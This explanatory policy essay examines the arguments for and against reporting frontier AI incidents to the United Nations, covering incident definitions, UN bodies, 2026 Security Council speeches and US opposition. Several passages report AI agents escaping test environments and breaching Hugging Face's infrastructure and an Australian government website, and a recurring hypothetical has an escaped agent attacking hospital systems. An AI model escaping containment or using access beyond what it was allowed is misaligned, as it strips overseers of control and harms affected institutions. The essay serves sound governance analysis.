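# Should frontier AI incidents be reported to the United Nations? The sceptics' arguments and the replies

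## What reporting AI incidents to the UN would involve

Governments already report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO) and events at nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked agency that deals with civil nuclear power. Since 2023, scientists and UN advisers have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). Under this arrangement, called UN-level reporting here, a government that learned of a serious incident involving one of the most capable AI systems would pass information about it to a body open to all UN member states, either inside the UN or in an agency linked to it.

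The UN Security Council heard calls for AI incident reporting on 23 September 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share news of threats. In Xinhua's account, neither man named the body that should receive the reports.

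That omission is common. Two days earlier, in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, had written that incidents after deployment should be "clearly monitored and reported". They had led the safety discussions at a UN meeting in Geneva that July. Yet they also listed three things the UN could do immediately: connect its scientists to its diplomats, draw up a common safety baseline, and pay for poorer countries to take part. They did not list a reporting system. Someone can want companies and governments to report AI incidents without wanting the reports to go to the UN.

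### What counts as an incident

The proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies make them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now, so any rule about "frontier" incidents needs somebody to keep the list of models current.

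An incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or could easily have done so. If the serious harm did not happen, the event is a near miss. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use a looser definition that sets no minimum level of seriousness, and they do not claim that it is ready for use. They report that there was no agreed definition as of July 2025.

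Wei and Heim also separate incidents from the flaws that come before them. Suppose a model will write working attack code if a user phrases the request in a certain way. That flaw is a hazard. Once the company releases the model, the outside world is exposed to the hazard, which they call a situation. If a user then reaches a hospital's network before an administrator cuts him off, that is a near miss. If he shuts the hospital down, it is a harm event. Reporting could begin at any of these points, but starting earlier will produce more reports, each less significant.

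Deciding which incidents count as AI incidents is harder still. *The United Nations' role in international AI governance*, which summarises a workshop that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, held with the UN's advisers on AI in February 2024, says, "It is unclear what constitutes an AI-specific incident." AI is a set of tools that people can apply in any field, so it lacks the clear boundaries that aviation has. When a self-driving car crashes, transport investigators already have a claim on the case. When AI helps to spread misinformation or carry out a cyberattack, it may only enlarge a harm that people were causing anyway. The Royal Society also wanted the UN's advisers to make clear whether near misses would count.

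Limiting reports to frontier AI excludes most car crashes but is less help in deciding which cyberattacks to report. If a gang uses a frontier model to write part of its code, investigators have to judge whether the attack would have succeeded without the model, and they can usually do that only after going through the logs. A government that waits for their judgement cannot send a quick warning, but if it reports sooner, it will sometimes report events that turn out to have little to do with AI.

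National rules offer no ready-made definition of an AI incident. In July 2025 Wei and Heim found only two jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's regulation of August 2023 requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government, while the European Union's AI Act provides for reports of "serious incidents" to national regulators. A banned text in China and a serious injury in the EU could both produce incident reports, so an international body would learn very little from the combined total.

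### Alerts, case reports and pooled records

A reporting system can provide three different things, and much of the disagreement depends on which one people have in mind. A hypothetical case shows the difference. An AI agent (a model that operates software by itself) escapes a company's test environment and starts breaking into hospital booking systems in several countries.

On the first night, one government sends the others a five-line message naming the booking software, the flaw the agent is exploiting, and the setting that closes it. This is an alert, a short warning sent within hours or days so that others can protect themselves. The sender doesn't need to know how the agent escaped, or even whose it is. But the recipients need a contact who is awake and a reason to believe a message they have no time to check. The sender must also trust the recipients, because anyone who reads the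 warning can use the flaw until the hospitals change the setting.

Four months later the same government circulates a thirty-page report on how the agent got out, which monitoring failed and what the company has changed since. A case report like this follows an investigation and explains what happened and why. A delay of a few weeks does little to reduce its value. It is useful because it is detailed, but the detail also makes people reluctant to write it. A frank account can expose a company to lawsuits and embarrass a government. It may also contain dual-use information, which helps defenders prevent a repeat but would also help attackers cause one. A case report therefore requires the most trust between writers and readers of the three products.

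A pooled record is a collection of many reports from which people can identify trends and common causes. Some years on, for example, an analyst might go through 300 reports from 40 countries and notice that in a third of them the agent had access rights its task did not require, a pattern no single report would have revealed. For this purpose, speed matters little, and reports can omit company names and most technical details. But they must follow the same definitions, and governments must keep sending them even when the news is bad. A pooled record is therefore vulnerable to politicisation, in which states decide what to report, or how to treat a report, based on political advantage instead of safety.

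Rough versions of a pooled record already exist. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that crawls the web for press stories about AI incidents and classifies them. The AI Incident Database, a private initiative, takes submissions from the public and filters them. Wei and Heim consider the private databases a good first step, but say they lack the backing of industry and government and often lack information that engineers could learn from.

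### Seven choices for a designer

"Reporting" can also mean different things. Wei and Heim studied nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and dams, and used them to develop a framework of seven dimensions on which reporting systems vary. The right-hand column below applies each dimension to the UN.

| Dimension | Options in Wei and Heim | The choice for a UN-level system |
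|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm | Is the aim to help states learn, or to hold someone responsible? |
| Actors who submit and receive reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | May only governments report, or companies and their staff as well? |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Does the theft of a model count, or only harm that a model does? |
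| Level of risk materialisation | Hazards, situations, near misses, harm events | Must harm have occurred? |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory by law | Is there a treaty duty, or an invitation? |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential, anonymous | Do other states learn which country reported? |
| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Does the body pass reports on, publish them, or send inspectors? |

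The choice of goal tends to settle several of the other design choices. Wei and Heim observe that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability because the two goals require conflicting designs, since a company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. They propose a separate system for each goal. Reporting is often divided by occupation or type of facility as well. The American aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians, and the IAEA has separate systems for nuclear power plants, fuel-cycle facilities and research reactors. A UN arrangement for AI could likewise consist of several systems with different rules.

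Reporting to the UN would also take two steps, where a national system takes one. A company would tell its government, and the government would tell the UN. The rules for each step could differ, so national law could require the company to report in full while the government remained free to send a summary, or nothing. Many governments would struggle with the second step. Developing countries need help with AI incident reporting, as the digital-trade partnership eTrade for all noted in its account of the Geneva meeting.

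Who receives the reports matters as much as who sends them. Two governments, or a small group, can share incident reports among themselves outside any universal body. Their channel may use the same forms and definitions as a UN system and still differ in who receives the reports, which is the point in dispute.

### What the UN has in December 2026

In December 2023 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts formed two months earlier, published an interim report in which one proposed function was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body's final report, reduced this to an agenda item in a twice-yearly policy dialogue. States would "share voluntarily" significant incidents that had "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". In the table's terms, this was voluntary reporting of severe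 incidents for learning. It could have produced case reports, but states could not have used it to send alerts.

The General Assembly, in which all member states sit, then left out even the agenda item. On 26 August 2025 it adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating two bodies. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets out their mandates.

One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. Their task is to write assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel's main product is an annual summary report, meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and it may add briefs on particular themes. It released a preliminary report in July 2026 and has since begun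 to publish briefs, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments with companies, researchers and civil society. Its purpose is to discuss international cooperation and "share best practices and lessons learned". The resolution lists seven topics for it, including safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source models. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

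Neither body has a mandate to receive incident reports, and the word "incident" does not occur in the resolution. A government could still describe something that went wrong at the Dialogue, since that would be a lesson learned, and the Panel could cite published accounts of incidents as evidence. But no state has a duty to tell either body anything, and the Assembly gave neither the job of checking, storing or passing on reports. It asked for discussions at the Dialogue to be "open, transparent and inclusive", a reasonable rule for a debate that would make it awkward to present a confidential case report. It also limited both bodies to the non-military domain, so an incident with a military AI system would fall outside their remit.

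The Co-Chairs of the first Dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026 (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026). The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence": the promise of AI for development when countries weigh it against the risks; the divides in infrastructure, skills and computing power; human rights, especially the protection of children; and the need for cooperation, because "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". Incident reporting is not among the four, though the last is broad enough to include it, along with almost any other form of cooperation. The Co-Chairs also noted that views still differ on the harder matter of "scope, priorities and institutional forms"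 (quoted by the Center on International Cooperation).

Only the General Assembly can add a reporting function, so two ambassadors could not have created one by writing it into their summary. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies during a review in 2027. Until then, governments that want UN-level reporting can ask for it in an existing forum, but they have no office to send reports to.

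### The sceptics' four arguments

Sceptics make four arguments against reporting AI incidents to the UN. They say that UN bodies are too slow for a technology whose failures can spread within hours, and that governments would have little of substance to report because private firms hold the facts. They also argue that the details that would make a report useful are too dangerous to circulate among 193 member states. Finally, they expect politics, above all the opposition of the United States since 2025, to leave the system with few or no reports.

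## The case for reporting to a universal body

France convened the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Besides Altman and Bengio, the Council heard Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Delangue could describe an incident at his own company. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

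Amodei made the plainest request, calling for international reporting mechanisms for serious safety incidents, along with common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification, and agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). An international mechanism could be a UN agency, a treaty among ten states or a line between two capitals. Amodei also spoke of agreements that every member state could support, but his example in El Balad's *رئيس "أنثروبيك": سوء إدارة الذكاء الاصطناعي قد يجعله خطراً على البشرية* was the ban on biological weapons. He does not name a body to receive incident reports in either account.

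Altman told the Council that competing countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology, according to Arab News. But Mint's *AI safety crisis reaches UN* noted that his company wanted the United States to lead the global effort on AI safety standards. The reporting systems and secure channels he asked for would suit an American-led group at least as well as a UN agency.

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* presented his common definition and shared reporting mechanism as part of making science independent of the companies and holding them to account. Bengio also wanted developers to monitor and report all security incidents. Both demands sound more like a system for regulating than one for learning.

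The governments were vaguer about reporting. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Emergency response would need alerts of some kind, but the press accounts don't include any detail from him on who would send them, or where. Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, spoke about testing models, giving governments a view of what AI companies are doing, and hardening defences against AI-enabled incidents, but did not ask for incident reports. He looked to the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, for global principles and standards. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, replied that the Council should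 concentrate on sharing best practices.

The UN was therefore the audience for these requests, but in the published speeches and press accounts, none of the speakers asked it to run the reporting.

Two days earlier, 22 political leaders had come closer. Their appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came from Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister. The signatories ask governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". Separately, they urge UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*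 (2026) quotes both passages. The leaders did not connect the two requests or include receiving reports among the institution's three tasks, though it would be an obvious place to send them.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the appeal and repeated the same three tasks. In November he asked the Security Council for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's account of that speech, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), does not mention incident reporting.

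Stubb would personally like a new UN agency modelled on the IAEA. But he left the form open so that governments with reservations about the UN would not reject the whole idea, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Støre also wanted the G20 and the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, to take up the subject because he considered them more focused. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) does not list the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories.

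### The proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency

A more definite proposal had appeared in July, in the week the Global Dialogue first met. It came from Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, who had both been involved in the UN advisory body that suggested an incident-reporting function in 2023. *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) responded to a newspaper article in which Altman had proposed a forum led by the United States. Chesterman and Hall thought such a forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise alone, but objected that Altman had not mentioned the UN.

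Chesterman and Hall's alternative is an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, "independent, science-based, globally representative". It would keep a global evidence base on AI, help governments build the capacity to regulate, and support common standards for safety testing, model evaluation, monitoring and incident reporting. It would also provide a trusted forum for sharing information about frontier risks. Chesterman and Hall say the agency would not "license every model", which leaves room for licensing some. They mention no inspectors or penalties, although the similarly named International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites.

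Chesterman and Hall do not settle who would report to whom. Their proposal mentions incident reporting once, among the subjects on which the agency would support common standards. On a narrow reading, companies would go on reporting to national regulators wherever the law requires it, and the agency would write the forms and try to make a report filed in Brussels comparable with one filed in Seoul. The trusted forum suggests something more ambitious, since governments could share there what they had learned from those reports. But Chesterman and Hall don't say whether governments would have to do so, whether a company could go to the forum directly, or what members could do with what they heard there. The proposal leaves open most of the seven choices in Wei and Heim's framework.

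"Waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis", Chesterman and Hall write, so a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies should start the work and gain legitimacy over time. They name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as countries with the interest and the capacity to build momentum. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but don't think either should be able to delay the start. They expect the coalition to grow because they see the main conflict as one between public authority and private power. They argue that governments of every alignment are struggling with technology that private companies develop with little oversight.

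Such a coalition could produce alerts and a useful record of harm on its members' territory long before it could count on case reports about causes. If the company in the hospital example is American and the hospitals are in Germany and India, the German and Indian governments could tell the forum on the first night which booking software the escaped agent was attacking and how to close the flaw. They could also add the attack to a pooled record. But four months later, the company would still have the account of how the agent got out, and the US government might not be a member.

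### What the Athens Roundtable recommended

A December 2025 meeting provided some of the practical detail that Chesterman and Hall leave out, though it did not choose a host for the system. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, brought 36 experts from 12 countries to a closed session of its Athens Roundtable, held that year in London. They included people from governments, AI safety institutes, frontier companies, the OECD and UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture). The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* presents the recommendations as ideas that gathered notable support, not as a consensus.

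Much of the advice concerns national law. The participants wanted governments to require companies to report severe incidents immediately, and to give them voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs. This would keep compulsory reports few while still gathering information on the smaller failures that often come before large ones. At the international level, they wanted shared repositories of incidents, so that countries could learn together and spot emerging patterns of harm, and secure channels that could carry alerts or case reports about incidents affecting several jurisdictions.

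The recommendation was for interoperable national systems, in which each country keeps its own rules but records incidents in a form that others can use. For this, the Future Society points to the OECD's common reporting framework and to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national AI institutes. It asks international institutions to set up secure channels and pay for capacity in countries that need it, but does not say that the UN should do this. Most participants favoured harmonised practices across borders, but others doubted that countries with different institutions, geopolitical positions and risk tolerances would manage it.

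Incidents mostly come to light through journalism, social media and lawsuits, and the Future Society wants more systematic monitoring. But it also warns that reporting rules without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them". Many organisations have never tested their response plans, so an alert to them may change very little, whichever international body sends it.

### Which reasons require every country to belong

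The most familiar argument for international reporting is that harm crosses borders. It assumes that an AI system in one country can do damage in another, that the damaged country needs information the first one holds, and that the first cannot be relied on to send it without a prior arrangement. The Future Society describes how a model can be developed in one country, run on infrastructure in a second and cause an incident in a third. The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence than its prominence at the Security Council suggests, because both companies have their headquarters in the United States. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, gave a better example the same day, when he said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June.

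Amodei told the Council that "no nation can manage this alone", and he is right if the premises hold. The argument shows only that the countries involved in an incident need a channel between them, which two governments could set up this year. But nobody knows beforehand which countries an incident will involve, especially if the agent is attacking software that hospitals use everywhere, so an alert may have to reach almost every country. A small group could do this by warning non-members too, or by publishing the warning once it is safe to do so. Universal membership would help, mainly because every government would already have a contact on the list.

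Pooling needs wide participation, but not every country has to take part. The argument assumes that serious incidents are rare in any single country but that their causes recur across countries. Suppose one careless permission setting leads to twelve incidents in a year, each in a different country. Each regulator sees one odd event. If four of those countries pool their reports, they see four events with the same cause, which is probably enough to prompt an investigation. Reports from the other eight would make the finding firmer and show how far the problem had spread.

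A pooled record needs the countries with the most relevant cases more than it needs every country. If the countries where frontier companies test their models stay out, the record will contain many failures in everyday use and hardly any escapes from test environments, and an analyst could easily conclude that escapes are rare. Mismatched definitions could also keep those cases out of the record. According to the Future Society's summary, an agent that escaped its test environment and did no damage could enter the AI Incident Database but not count as a serious incident in the EU. The OECD or another limited group could keep the pooled record and publish the results for everyone else.

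Countries without frontier developers have a stronger case for a universal body. They depend on systems that other countries' companies build, and they have little to offer in exchange for information about what went wrong. If reports go first to a company's own government and then to that government's partners, other countries will hear last or not at all. Chesterman and Hall add that most states lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI and will import rules and tools they had no part in making. Such states are also badly placed to investigate incidents themselves. One might know that its hospitals were under attack without knowing that the same agent had hit three other countries the week before.

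A smaller group cannot answer this complaint just by working well, because the complaint comes from the countries it leaves out. Those countries need a right to be told when an incident affects them. In principle, the governments that oversee frontier developers could grant that right without creating an agency, by promising to notify any country harmed by their companies' systems. A common institution would still give a small state somewhere to object if a government broke its promise, and people to help it understand a technical warning. The right has to extend to every country, but its value depends on a few governments accepting the duty to notify. An agency with 190 members but without the United States or China would look nearly universal, yet it might have little to tell its members about how an incident began.

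The argument from legitimacy is the only one of the four that requires universal membership. Its first premise is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, or, as Bengio told the Council, "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". The second is that a reporting system involves such decisions: which harms are serious, who hears about them, how long a company's name stays secret and whose emergency comes first. If frontier AI affects every country, then only a body open to all of them can give each a say. Chesterman and Hall describe this as a seat at the table, which the UN offers every country and a club of powerful states or companies does not. Altman accepts much of the first premise. He told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people should help to shape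 them. He can still prefer an American-led forum, because a government can be accountable to its own citizens without being accountable to those of other countries.

Legitimacy matters more in making the rules than in reading the reports. All member states could agree on what counts as a serious incident and review each year whether small countries had received their warnings, while the message about the booking software went only to governments whose hospitals used it. A country that has a seat but no experts to send also has less than an equal voice. The coalition that Chesterman and Hall would start with has the same defect they find in Altman's forum, at least for its first years, because most of the world would be waiting to join.

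## Who opposes UN reporting, and what they would have instead

The United States government does not want the UN to govern AI in any form. Cameron Kerry, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, wants governments to work together on AI, but in smaller groups that he thinks can move faster. Others would give the UN plenty of work on AI, mainly agreeing norms and training officials, but leave the handling of risks to somebody else. All three views count against sending incident reports to the UN, but they would lead to very different systems. Under Kerry's approach, for example, the American government could still tell other countries about an escaped agent, though not all of them at once.

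### What the United States has rejected

American opposition is fairly recent. In March 2024 the United States led a General Assembly resolution on AI, as Kerry recalls in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint* (2024). In August 2025, seven months into Donald Trump's second term, it let the Assembly create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus, although any member could have asked for a vote. The United States was willing to vote alone at that meeting, where it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

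The first refusal came a month later, on 24 September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control" over AI. The United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), also records his reasons. He thought that broad regulation stifles innovation and encourages centralisation, and that centralisation makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He put his trust in free citizens, independent nations and cooperation between statesmen. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations he thought were holding back progress.

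The worry about tyranny is separate from the worry about cost, and it applies more to an agency with the power to license models or close data centres than to an office that only receives warnings and passes them on. Such an office would control nothing, but it would know a good deal about American companies, and a government might reasonably dislike that too.

A month later American diplomats repeated the position in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. Their *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" and said that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. But it also said that ransomware and other attacks on energy, communications and health care were problems shared globally, so it was important for UN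 members to keep promoting a secure cyberspace through the same committee.

Those two subjects are hard to separate in practice. When an AI agent breaks into a hospital's booking system, the hospital has suffered a cyberattack, and an American official could discuss it as one at the UN without accepting any UN role in controlling AI. Promoting a secure cyberspace is very different from reporting incidents, but the government that made this statement did not claim that harm done through computers across borders is outside the UN's remit.

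The objection grew stronger in February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the Panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The European Union, speaking also for Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea, welcomed the Panel, so the United States disagreed with most of its allies.

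The American representative described the Panel and the Dialogue as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The United States still takes part in other UN bodies, and at the start of the same meeting the Assembly appointed an American, without a vote, to the unit that inspects the UN's administration.

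On 20 February, eight days after the vote, Kratsios led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said there, as SpaceDaily reported in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). His speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), gives a fuller argument than his brief remarks at the Security Council. He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He said that international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue, keep up "a general atmosphere of fear", and that policy built on fear and speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

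Kratsios's historical example was nuclear power, a source of abundance that he said the world had left unrealised for decades. People who want an AI agency modelled on the IAEA see the same history as one in which governments made a dangerous technology safer by building an institution.

The argument that regulation favours established companies has some merit against licensing, since a large firm can afford lawyers and a start-up often can't. It is much weaker against reporting frontier incidents, because that duty would fall mainly on the few established companies that make the most capable models.

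Kratsios also urged his audience to pursue what he called AI sovereignty instead. A country would buy the best available chips, data centres and models, mostly American, and run them on its own territory under its own laws while its national companies developed their own. To help, he announced a programme to fit partner countries' companies into the American system, a corps of technical volunteers under the Peace Corps, and loans and other finance through several American agencies and a new World Bank fund. He also announced an initiative on industry-led standards for secure AI agents.

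None of this would tell a buyer when its model has failed elsewhere. If anything, the plan makes incident reports more useful, because as more ministries and hospitals run American models on their own machines, more of them will need to hear about failures that could also happen to them. American suppliers can write such warnings into their contracts, and perhaps they will, but the buyer would then depend on the company with the most to lose from sending them.

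The United States took part in the Global Dialogue even though Kratsios had criticised it. A senior adviser from his office went to Geneva in July 2026 and spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

According to Arab News, President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice. He also said he would rather call it "superintelligence". The next day Kratsios warned the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as Anews reports in *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He said American representatives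 would make laws for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people.

Kratsios told the Council that Washington had worked with frontier companies on testing new models, clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses, and set up "cybersecurity clearinghouses for coordination on vulnerability mitigation", according to remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The clearinghouses are close to an alert system. An executive order that Trump signed in June told the Treasury to create one through which industry and the operators of critical infrastructure could voluntarily coordinate on finding and patching flaws, according to Tanner and colleagues. So the American government sees the value of warning a hospital about a flaw before a human or AI attacker finds it, but has chosen to run that service nationally.

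Trump returned to the subject on 19 November at an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. He said AI was almost entirely positive but had some negative sides that needed great care. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, he then said the United States opposed any globalist regulation of AI, or any measure meant to control and stifle it, and would not let that happen.

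The texts of September 2025, October 2025 and New Delhi do not mention reporting AI incidents to the UN or anyone else. In press accounts of the speeches of September and November 2026, Trump and Kratsios again reject governance, regulation, a global regulator or a scheme of control. The claim that the United States has rejected incident reporting to the UN is therefore an inference.

The inference is safe for some designs. A treaty obliging governments to report would be a rule made above the national level, and with inspections it would plainly be the sort of control Kratsios has in mind. A voluntary exchange of alerts is harder to classify. Kratsios told the Council that the UN should concentrate on sharing best practices, and a warning about a flaw in booking software goes only slightly beyond that.

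The February vote is the best reason to expect a refusal anyway. If American diplomats regard a Panel that only summarises published research as an overreach, they will probably say the same of an office that holds unpublished facts about American companies. The only sign of flexibility is that they objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which may be diplomatic courtesy or may mean that they would accept a different design.

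### Kerry's case for smaller groups

Kerry was also answering a UN plan, but from a different starting point. A draft of the final report by the UN's advisory body on AI, leaked in July 2024, proposed a policy forum of member states, an exchange for technical standards, a global fund and an AI office inside the UN Secretariat. Kerry liked the parts about helping poorer countries and objected to most of the rest. His essay is about AI governance as a whole and mentions incident reporting only in passing, as one of the things the OECD already tracks. But his argument now suits people who want governments to share information about incidents outside the UN.

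The draft claimed that the world had a "governance deficit" in AI, partly because 118 countries had joined none of seven major initiatives outside the UN. Kerry first replied that somebody was already performing every risk-management function the draft named. At least 70 countries had AI strategies, and by one count there were some 450 governance initiatives. This argument is weaker for incident reporting than for principles and codes, which are plentiful. In 2024 no international body received governments' reports of serious AI incidents, and a monitor that collects press stories does not fill that gap.

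His second step is that smaller, like-minded groups have moved faster than 193 states with very different interests could, and have produced more concrete results. He points to the Hiroshima Process, which began as a Japanese project in the G7. It drew on talks between the United States and the EU and on promises that leading companies had made to the White House, and it produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. By May 2024, a wider circle of 53 countries had endorsed the code. This is evidence that smaller groups can agree on a text quickly. But the speed of an alert depends on how quickly governments pass on a message once the text exists, so a large body that needed five years to agree on a reporting form might still circulate a report within an hour.

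Third, Kerry writes that climate scientists can draw on a vast store of weather observations from all over the world, while most data about AI is known only to a fairly small group of experts. He concludes that AI is "far from ripe for centralized governance". If he is right, this favours sending case reports to small groups, since a technical account of a containment failure is of little use to an office where nobody can follow it. But for a pooled record, it favours wide participation, since the store of weather observations exists because people in many countries took readings and sent them in. AI has no such store yet, and collecting incident reports is one way to start it.

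Finally, Kerry argues that networks are robust. If governments are connected through several groups, a failure in one does not cut them off, and information travels by the quickest route. This suits alerts rather well, since a ministry that missed a warning from the G7 might get it from the OECD or a neighbour. But nobody in a network is responsible for the countries at its edge. If four groups passed on the warning about the booking software, each could assume that another had told a small country that belongs to none of them. The groups could solve this by choosing one of them to notify everybody else, but that would mean building a small part of the universal system they were meant to replace.

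Kerry disputes that his networks leave most of the world out. He notes that G7 summits bring in leaders from the African Union and elsewhere, and he names 19 countries from the Global South that take part in the OECD's work, the Hiroshima circle or the British-led safety summit of 2023. Only three of the 19 are African, however, and taking part in a summit or endorsing a code is a weaker connection than being on an emergency contact list.

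The smaller groups have done only modest work on incidents since then. The OECD has done the most, with its press monitor and its common reporting framework. Kerry observes that EU law and General Assembly resolutions have both borrowed AI definitions from the OECD, so the UN could end up adopting an OECD definition of an AI incident instead of drafting its own.

The G7 has mostly just discussed incident sharing. Its leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, and heads of frontier AI companies joined them for the first time. Tanner and colleagues list incident sharing among the main AI subjects at the meeting, along with supply chains and infrastructure. They describe commitments on protecting children from harmful AI, but none on sharing incidents.

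The Hiroshima Process's reporting framework had been updated the month before, on the margins of a ministers' meeting, but the leaders' texts did not mention the process at all. The framework's name can mislead, because companies use it to describe how they manage risks, and a firm can file a complete report without mentioning anything that went wrong.

Kerry wrote when the White House was helping to drive these groups. Two years later the G7 had the same seven member countries, including the home government of the same companies, and it had not produced a channel for incidents either. Agreement is easier in a small group, but some member still has to want it. Supporters of small groups can reasonably reply that the incidents of summer 2026 came after the Évian summit, so the next G7 summit will be a fairer test.

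### A UN limited to norms and training

Kerry would have the UN concentrate "relentlessly" on spreading the benefits of AI. He thinks its membership gives it a decisive advantage in this, because the countries that lack computing power and trained people are all members. A UN office for AI would bring other parties together and leave policy to them. Networks of capable states would deal with risk, while the UN would deal with access and skills.

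Many governments also give priority to capacity-building, whether or not they accept the division. The organisers of the Geneva meeting collected more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before it. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In February, China urged the Scientific Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

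These governments shouldn't be counted as opponents of UN-level reporting, though. A health ministry can want trained staff more than a warning system and still want both. In February, Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, called for comprehensive international frameworks in which developing countries have a fair part.

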